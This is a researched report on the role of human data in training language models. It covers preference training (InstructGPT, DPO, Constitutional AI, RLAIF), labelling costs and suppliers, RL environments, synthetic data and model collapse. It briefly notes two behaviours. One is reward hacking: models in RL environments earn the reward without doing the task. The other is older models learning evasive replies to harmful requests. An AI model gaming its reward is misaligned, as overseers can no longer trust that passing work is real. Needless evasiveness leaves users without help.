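Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and applies the same formula to the language model itself. An answer's score becomes β × ln(new probability / old probability), where the old probability comes from the model before this training and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. With a β of 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises the predicted preference from 50% to only 53%, so training continues to widen the gap between their probabilities. DPO is simpler to run, but in its basic form the model learns only from the pairs in the dataset, not from its own new attempts.

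### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 requests. Each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs, so the reward model learned from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. For reinforcement learning, the team used another 31,144 requests without labels.

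In the main test, contractors compared the models' answers to requests from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3.

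If both sizes of GPT-3 saw the same amount of text, this is a compute-efficiency gain of about 135-fold, but only as measured by raters' preferences. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, which implies a gain below 1 on those tests. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain for better web text is based on benchmark scores, so it should not be compared with the 135-fold gain.

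The Bradley-Terry formula also converts win rates into differences in score. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a difference of 1.73, and its 71% win rate against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt corresponds to 0.90. The prompt therefore closed about half of the gap without any labels. Two researchers had each spent an hour in a contest to write it.

InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on the demonstrations, a difference of 1.01. On this scale, preference labels account for about 58% of the gain over plain GPT-3 and demonstrations for 42%, when the labels are added last. Calculating a Shapley value would also require a model trained on preference labels alone, which Ouyang and colleagues don't report. The scale is rough, since it would place GPT-3 with the good prompt above the demonstration-only model, whereas the contractors ranked it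 below.

The kind of human data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from Flan, a public collection of language tasks, but contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time. Such collections consist largely of classification and question answering, while more than half of the requests from OpenAI's customers were for writing or brainstorming.

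### New ability or easier access

Such a large effect from so little data suggests the model already had most of the ability. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from public sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated its answers as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model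 trained on human feedback.

These figures include ties, so 43% doesn't mean that LIMA nearly matched GPT-4. The comparison with DaVinci003 also doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels, because the two systems started from different pretrained models. The result still shows that a good base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant. But crowd workers who compare single answers may notice tone and layout more than reasoning errors.

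Tests with right and wrong answers support the hypothesis less. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples gave much better results on school mathematics and multi-step questions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what fine-tuning teaches and added it to base models. This made them safe and polite, but they still did worse than fully trained models on mathematics and truthfulness.

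Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the vague terms with a measure based on the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model. In tests on SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, later training made it possible to get the same strong performance with far shorter programs. By this measure, the models had the ability before that training, but someone had to supply much more information to use it.

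Preference training can raise scores on ordinary tests. The Olmo team's machine-made preference pairs did so, and InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text (21% against 41%). But most of the evidence suggests that general preference labels mainly make existing abilities easier to use. A skilled user, who can write a good prompt, would therefore lose less without them than an ordinary user would.

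### Replacing the raters with a model

Anthropic tested early on whether a model could do the raters' work. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. They began with a model trained on human labels of helpfulness alone, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. About ten short principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels of harm that would usually be needed.

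Crowd workers who talked to the models found the new one less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels. Part of this advantage probably comes from a change in instructions. Raters in Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the older models learned to give them, but the new evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

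Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model in the study on the same pairs of answers, labelled either by people or by the largest PaLM 2 model, and asked human evaluators to judge the results. For summaries of Reddit posts, evaluators preferred the model trained on human labels to a baseline trained on neither set of labels 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. For conversations where the aim was to avoid harm, evaluators rated 64% of the baseline's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

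In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as the labeller and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The table shows the gain over the baseline in percentage points for both studies. Where a result is a win rate, the gain is the win rate minus 50%.

| Task | AI labeller | Gain with human labels | Gain with AI labels | Gain kept with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
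| Summaries | PaLM 2 | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Helpful chat | PaLM 2 | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| Harmless chat | PaLM 2 | 12 | 24 | 200% |
| Summaries | GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.2 | 90% |
| Helpful and harmless chat | GPT-4o | 5.7 | −0.8 | none |

The last column shows what happens when a model takes over labelling from people, which is close to the freezing measure of a share. For summaries, new human labels accounted for at most about a tenth of the gain, and the differences Lee and colleagues found on summaries and helpful chat are small enough that they could be due to chance. The last row shows that this doesn't hold for every task. Xu and colleagues deliberately didn't tune the judge's instructions to the data, whereas Lee and colleagues chose the best instructions for each task, which may explain some of the difference. Both labelling models are far weaker than current models, so the shares may now be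 higher.

### Asking people only about the hard cases

Xu and colleagues, at Microsoft, then tested a mixed method. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. Pairs where the reward model only weakly supports GPT-4o's choice, or contradicts it, are the most likely to be mislabeled. The method automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends other doubtful pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process.

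On the helpful and harmless chat data, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The final chatbot beat the baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% when people labelled every pair. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave a much smaller improvement, and five rounds without any human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. However, accuracy near 90% is well above the rate at which human raters usually agree with one another, so the reference labels were probably unusually consistent. With ordinary raters, the method might reduce human labelling by less.

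Disagreement among AI judges can also help find doubtful pairs. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people checked 100 pairs of grammatical corrections that three AI judges had compared. Where the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of pairs where the judges had been unanimous and 57.9% of pairs where they had split. But people also agreed with one another less on the split pairs, so sending a pair to a person doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

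The strongest evidence for careful human labelling comes from the Chinese company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and tested ways of correcting them, scoring the resulting reward models on reward-model benchmarks. In the first round, filtering by AI judges alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already checked improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

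A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the final collection scored 75.2 on average, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8. This is a newer example of careful labelling mattering more than size, although the smaller model also had a more recent base model. Models guided by the human labels produced most of the final labels.

Other results vary with the task and the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a small classifier to fill in missing labels from a model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation, training on these labels gave better results than training on 50,000 original ones under one method, but worse results under DPO. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI-built websites, finds that a reward model trained on enough human preferences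 about websites can be more accurate than a general AI judge.

### What people still contribute

People still contribute in several ways when a model does the labelling. They write the principles, and Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. Crowd workers wrote many of the requests that provoked harmful answers. Anthropic's starting model had already been trained on human helpfulness labels, and its reward model used them too. Lee and colleagues selected the instructions for their AI judge by comparing its choices with 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that many systems keep some human supervision for this purpose.

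The 90% in the table therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing human labels altogether. Without any earlier human labels, the judge itself might be worse, and nobody could check it. Neither study tested that case.

Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summaries, slightly above the 73 to 77% agreement between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, which are probably easier.

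### Returns to more labels

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the benefit grows with the number of labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters because they needed 300,000 labels and a known right answer. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new requests. The improvement in true quality, as judged by the large model, closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels.

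The gain grows very slowly as labels are added. On the fitted curve, going from 600 labels to 1,200 adds more than going from 300,000 to 600,000. By the theoretical formula, 1% more labels at 300,000 would raise the gain by about 0.04%, or by 0.08% if only one answer in a thousand is relevant to any given request. These small percentages measure the value of adding labels to an already large set, so they don't imply that the first few thousand labels were worth little.

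The number of labels also limits how hard a developer can train against the reward model. Selecting answers with higher scores improves quality at first. As selection gets stronger, more of the selected answers are ones with scores too high for their true quality, and true quality levels off or falls. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the distance the model is allowed to move from its starting point should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. For a developer who picks the best of several answers, ten times as many labels justify choosing among roughly ten times as many candidates.

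Adding real labels can help even less. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncorrected pairs, their reward model did no better than the original. *WorldPM* (2025) finds that more preference data makes reward models steadily better at spotting deceptive answers and helps larger models on questions with definite answers, but does not consistently improve results on subjective preferences.

Disagreement between labelers probably explains part of the reward model's error, and more labels would not remove that part. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs of responses. If their differences were random, a perfect reward model could match an individual contractor on at most 84% of such pairs. OpenAI's reward model reached 72%.

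Random labeling mistakes do less damage than one might expect. Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of their labels, with more reversals on close pairs to make the errors realistic, and the benefit still grew along nearly the same curve. Lee and colleagues' smallest judge model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, yet the model trained on its labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the largest judge's labels.

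Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones because they don't average out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that human labellers may favour long answers and reward confidence in a wrong answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it models human errors as random and only AI errors as a consistent bias, such as one towards long answers. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways of finding wrong labels, such as a vote among several reward models, but models that share a bias will tend to miss the same errors.

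### When the model knows more than the rater

As models improve, raters find it harder to tell which of two expert-level answers is correct. A rater who is right 55% of the time needs about 30 times as many independent judgments to settle a comparison as one who is right 75% of the time. At 50%, the labels carry no information. If raters mistake polished errors for correct answers so often that they are right less than half the time, more labels make the model worse.

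Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this is already a problem for unaided raters. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Labels from people who also had search engines, AI assistants and written guidelines for each pair improved it by 3.2 points. People still made the final decisions, but much of the improvement came from the help they received, some of it from AI systems. For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid this problem by checking the result with a program, and some have trained reasoning models without human demonstrations.

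Other labels record what people want, such as which of two websites they would rather use. A more capable model may predict these choices better, but it can't correct them, because the label measures the choice itself. Such labels lose value only as models become able to predict them, and developers need fresh human choices to check the predictions.

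## What laboratories pay for human data

Developers still pay people for judgments and demonstrations, and the amount they pay is indirect evidence of how useful they expect this data to be. Much of the money goes to companies that recruit professionals, organise their work and sell the results.

The most detailed figures are for Mercor, a San Francisco company that began by making hiring software. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report on one of its financial documents. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work. By June it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year. In November its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for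 the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Handshake, which started as a job site for graduates, has grown even faster. Its annualised revenue from AI training rose from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

Estimates of the older firms' revenue conflict. Sacra's *Surge AI* puts Surge's annualised revenue at $1.2 billion in 2024, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025. But Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, thought in January that the annual rate was closer to $1 billion. They put Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while Bloomberg reported about $870 million. Scale has since lost much of its business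 with laboratories, which didn't want Meta, now a part-owner of Scale, to see what data they were buying.

Mercor, Surge and Handshake together take in about $4.4 billion a year, according to the latest figures. That sum combines annualised monthly revenue with a full year's revenue, and includes revenue from some customers who don't build general-purpose models. It also leaves out Scale, dozens of smaller suppliers and the laboratories' own staff. OpenAI is building an in-house data team, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Laboratories' total spending on human data is therefore probably several billion dollars a year, but outsiders can't estimate it much more precisely.

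### What the money buys

Contractors design tasks, write example solutions with explanations, write grading rules and sometimes grade the model's attempts. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for this work in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Laboratories also buy recordings of people at work. In China, a record of one user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450), and a complete recording of a work task for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). People in the industry gave these prices to the Chinese technology publication 硅星人Pro, which reported them in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

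RL environments are a newer and fast-growing purchase. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and suppliers, give an example in which developers rebuild the home-rental site Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters. Someone then writes tasks, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and works out the right answers so that a program can check the model's.

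Testing takes up much of the remaining work. Models often earn the reward without doing the task, and closing these loopholes takes many rounds. The difficulty also has to suit the model, which learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Buyers typically want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, a second person can try the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that it is possible.

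Kourabi and Patel report that a website copy costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A good replica of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, can cost about $300,000. According to Barber and Denain, each task costs another $200 to $2,000, and one copy may support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 website copy with 200 tasks would therefore cost between $60,000 and $420,000 in total, most of it for the tasks.

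Training on those tasks could cost more than buying them. Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute per task, or $480,000 for 200 tasks. Because a faulty task can waste that compute, a laboratory may do better to pay $2,000 for a task that works than $200 for one that doesn't.

Coding environments are in the greatest demand, and developers can make many of them from existing code. Kourabi and Patel give the example of SWE-rebench, a public collection. Its builders started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept those that project maintainers had accepted, that described a problem clearly and that came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project. Software then ran the tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and every failing test passed after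 it. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes.

Automatic checks miss some faults. 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark with similar tasks, and that a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%.

### Three times the cost of compute, or a tenth

Zhu and Kang estimated in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models. But *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, puts AI companies' spending at billions of dollars a year on external data and tens of billions on compute. That ratio of roughly one to ten is about thirty times lower than Zhu and Kang's.

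Most of the disagreement is about which compute to count. Zhu and Kang counted only the final training runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Before a final run, developers also use compute to try out ideas, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations in each released model's final run, then converted it to dollars using the chips' speed, the fraction of that speed that developers usually achieve, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00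 per chip-hour. They compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, it falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on them.

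If these shares are typical, labelling in 2024 cost between 30% and 70% as much as all R&D compute, not 3.1 times as much. The labelling total is also too large for a fair comparison, because Zhu and Kang counted the labelling firms' revenue from every customer, including companies with no model in the compute total. Sacra lists two such companies, Google and Microsoft, among Surge's main customers.

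| Spending on data | Spending on compute | Data as a share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling firms' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of six models | 310% |
| The same | R&D compute, if final runs are 9.6% to 22.6% of it | 30% to 70% |
| Revenue of Scale and Surge, 2024 | R&D compute of OpenAI alone, 2024 | 41% to 52% |
| Anthropic's possible spending on RL environments | R&D compute of OpenAI, projected for 2026 | 5% |

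The third row does not rely on scaling up from final runs. Scale and Surge together took in about $2.1 to $2.6 billion, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute. Adding the other laboratories' compute would bring the percentage well below 41%. The last row compares two companies and covers only one kind of data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 article in The Information, which said Anthropic was considering paying more than $1 billion for environments over the next year. OpenAI's projected compute bill was about $19 billion.

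Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, a billion dollars a year for environments would equal about 6% of compute and infrastructure spending. It would be a larger share of research spending, since the reported expense probably includes running Claude for customers.

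Zhu and Kang also expected data costs to exceed compute costs by a growing margin. They reported that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attributed most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor. But Mercor's annualised revenue was then growing from $1 million to $100 million, which is far too small an increase to explain 88-fold growth in a total that included Scale's $870 million. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates. OpenAI's R&D compute spending is on course to nearly quadruple between 2024 and 2026. Spending on human data has grown very quickly, but there is no good evidence that it has grown faster than spending on research compute.

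Counting what laboratories spend to generate their own data would narrow the gap. Transformer cites guesses that they use about 20% of their compute for this, which for OpenAI would be almost $4 billion this year. But that money pays for chips, so it is a poor measure of the value of what people supply.

### Pricing the writing that nobody paid for

Spending figures don't include the largest human contribution, the text used in pretraining. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would have cost developers to hire people to write it. The paper assumes that a person types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A thousand words then cost about $2.14. At that price, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would cost about $24 billion.

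They applied the method to 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and concluded that the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is so high largely because its training was cheap. The ratio rises whenever someone finds a cheaper way to train on the same text.

The assumed wage and typing speed are deliberately low. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write by this method, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At that rate, Llama 3's text would cost about $9 trillion.

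Neither figure is a plausible estimate of what a developer would spend, because one that had to pay for each word would buy far fewer. It would commission the most useful material, train on it several times and leave out most of the forum posts and marketing copy. Kandpal and Raffel set out to price an equally useful dataset, but they priced one of equal length. Their estimate is better evidence of how much unpaid work developers have used than of how much that work improved the models.

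They argue that developers should pay the people who wrote the training text. For three of the ten companies they examined, the bill would exceed annual revenue even at these wages. They also give the opposing case, in which a programmer reads a blog post, uses it to speed up an employer's software and gets a raise. Few people would say that the programmer owes the blogger money. The dispute is about what developers owe, and a model gains the same ability from a page whether or not anyone paid for it.

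Zhu and Kang use similar reasoning for one of their examples. MiniMax trained its M1 model on about 140,000 reinforcement-learning samples, using about $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 each, the samples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. This is an estimate of what human labelling might have cost, and MiniMax may have paid far less. Even $14 million would be a tenth of the $141 million it spent on R&D compute in a year.

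### Why price is not contribution

A developer pays for data when it can't get something equally good for less. Web pages are plentiful and mostly free to collect, so another million cost almost nothing, even though no language model could exist without the first few billion. Grading rules written by a lawyer are expensive because few people can write them and they weren't already online.

The price of a coding task can differ greatly from its usefulness. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, where programmers had already written the fixes and tests for their own purposes. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, commissioning the same number would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

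Some spending also adds nothing to progress across the field. If three laboratories each commission a copy of Slack, total spending triples, but their models learn much the same skills. Barber and Denain found that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as those the supplier can sell to several laboratories. The extra money compensates the supplier for lost sales and keeps competitors from training on the same tasks, but doesn't improve the environment. Annual spending can also understate the contribution of human data, because laboratories reuse environments for later models, so a year's purchases can be much smaller than the stock in use.

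A spending share can indicate how much value companies expect from the next dollar. If a sensible laboratory expected more improvement from another dollar of data than from another dollar of compute, it would move money from compute to data until the two were equal. If it then spends one dollar on data for every ten on compute, one percent more data costs a tenth as much as one percent more compute, so the laboratory must expect about a tenth of the benefit. This reasoning applies only to small changes in spending, so it does not show how much would be lost if the laboratory stopped buying data.

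It also assumes that laboratories can judge the data and buy as much as they want. 硅星人Pro describes reports of suppliers selling synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, and says that laboratories have begun to calculate the return on each purchase, run ablations and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Some earlier spending was evidently wasted, so the data's share of budgets overstates what it was worth. Shortages make that share understate the data's worth. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality was limiting revenue. If laboratories would buy more good tasks at today's prices but can't get them, the next task is worth more to them than it costs.

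## Human data inside synthetic data and distillation

Developers who can't buy or collect enough human data can use models to generate more data. For example, more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's training text are synthetic. Synthetic data still carries information from humans, which enters at different points depending on how developers make the data.

| Method | What people supply | What machines add |
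|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing web pages | The pages, the rewriting instructions and the text behind the rewriting model | New wording and format, and some facts that the rewriting model remembers |
| Writing textbooks or problems from prompts | Topics or seed problems, instructions and the text behind the writing model | Condensed explanations and new combinations of known facts |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader | Problems, reference answers, grading rules and pretraining text | Attempts, and the discovery of which ones work |
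| Distilling a stronger model | Questions, and all the human data behind the stronger model | The stronger model's answers, including skills it gained by trial and error |

### Rephrased web pages

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a web page according to an instruction, such as to turn it into questions and answers. BeyondWeb, a dataset made this way, comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in good results. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) reports tests on models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 180 billion tokens. The model trained on BeyondWeb averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 61.1% for one trained on a synthetic dataset from Nvidia and 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a web corpus with little curation. The BeyondWeb model reached the RedPajama model's final score 7.7 times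 as fast.

The 7.7 figure overstates the effect of rephrasing, because DatologyAI started with high-quality pages, while RedPajama is mostly unfiltered. A smaller experiment in the same paper controls for this difference. A model trained on two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5% on these benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with 10 billion tokens of new human text raised the score to 46.2%, while replacing it with a rephrased version of the same pages raised it to 49.2%, a gain about five times as large.

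Format probably explains part of this, since the benchmarks consist of questions and under 3% of web text is conversational. The rewriting model had also been trained on trillions of tokens beyond those 10 billion, and it may have added facts from them.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of rephrasing web pages. For each one, the team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens, usually half rephrased text and half good web text. The best ordinary web corpus, DCLM, scored an average of 13.77 across 12 benchmarks. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems scored 15.31 and as tables 14.83, but paraphrasing them in the style of Wikipedia scored only 13.14. The team used four formats of its own design to make FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens: word problems, tables, tutorials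 and FAQs. The best of FinePhrase's four parts scored 17.18.

With the word-problem instruction, using a rewriting model larger than 1 billion parameters did not help. Google's Gemma 3 produced better training text at 1 billion parameters (15.31) than at 27 billion (14.76), although a version with 270 million did worse than either. In DatologyAI's tests, the gains leveled off at a larger size. The score rose from 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 48.8% with 3 billion, then only to 49.2% with 8 billion. The size at which gains level off seems to depend on how complicated the instruction is, since Niklaus and colleagues also found that 4 billion parameters beat 1 billion when the instruction asked the model to plan before rewriting. Most of the content evidently comes from the page, because the 27-billion-parameter version should have done best if the rewriting model were the main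 source of knowledge.

Variety in a model's outputs mattered more for producing good training text than how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3 followed the word-problem instruction perfectly in a sample, but 7,619 of 10,000 of its outputs opened with the same word. SmolLM2 often left its solutions incomplete and still produced better training text.

The quality of the source pages also matters, but good human text in the mix can make up for much of the harm from poor sources. When Niklaus and colleagues used the same pages for the human and rephrased halves of the mix, the score ranged from 9.63 with poor pages to 14.30 with good ones. When the human half always contained good pages, scores ranged only from 12.99 to 14.77. Even the lowest of these was above the 11.82 from training on the good pages alone. Rephrasing can therefore recover some value from pages that a filter would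 discard, which would raise the usable share of the web above the 10 to 40% that Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

Removing the human half of the mix can lower the score. Tutorials alone scored 12.32, against 14.30 when mixed with web text, though word problems alone did almost as well as the mix. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and found a similar pattern. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Their web text was unfiltered, so careful filtering might have achieved some of the same gain.

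### Textbooks and problems written from prompts

A model can also write training text without a source page. Kang and colleagues took random keywords from Common Crawl and had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters about them. Models trained only on these chapters did clearly worse than models trained on web text. Models trained on a mix with one-third textbooks overtook those trained on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but their advantage appeared to shrink as model size increased.

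The human content of a model-written textbook is hard to see because the model learned it during training. In one of DatologyAI's tests, simple summaries of web pages nearly matched Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a larger model wrote from prompts (46.7% against 47.1%). Much of what a generated textbook offers may therefore be a condensed version of what people had already put on the web.

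*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, goes furthest in replacing web text. The team expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles, or about 80 million tokens, into SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens. One model writes varied questions about each passage and another writes reasoning and answers. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the articles and also compiled the list of the 50,000 most important ones, which the team used as its starting point. The team also used about 3,000 existing templates for arithmetic problems.

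The thousandfold expansion relied on more human data than the count of 80 million includes. The question-writing model is a version of Gemma 3, and the team trained both writing models on examples from a leading commercial-scale model. The count leaves out the human text used to train Gemma 3 and the commercial-scale model.

With the same compute, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat models trained on English Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after those models had extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model trailed Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points and did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge. An earlier version of SYNTH scored 10.03 in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, well below DCLM. A model that reworks a passage can't add accurate information about a subject that neither the passage nor its own training text covers.

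### Model collapse

Training models on other models' output risks losing material from the original data, as a simple resampling example shows. Suppose a collection holds 100 different pages, and a crude model generates 100 pages by picking from the collection at random, with repeats allowed. About 63 of the originals will appear at least once. If the next model learns only from that output, about 47 originals will remain, and after ten rounds about 16 will. The process cannot bring back a lost page. Pages with several copies are less likely to be lost than pages with one, so rare material tends to disappear first.

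Shumailov and colleagues made a problem with synthetic data famous in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that they showed language models and simpler generative models gradually lose information about the original data when they train on their own output. In the standard version of the experiment, each round's output replaces the earlier data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) studies what happens when developers keep the old data and add synthetic data to it. In its mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if new data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulates.

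Estimating an average from a sample shows why. Call the variance of the first estimate, made from human data, 1. If each new sample comes from the previous estimate and replaces the old data, every round adds another 1, so the variance is 2 after one synthetic round and 10 after nine. If the samples accumulate, the second batch is only half of the pool and adds 1/4, the third adds 1/9, and so on:

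1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit. The result is reassuring about collapse, since the synthetic batches do little harm here, but not about progress, since they carry no new information about the world. Ten batches of fresh human data would have cut the variance to 0.1, while one human batch and nine synthetic ones leave it above 1.5.

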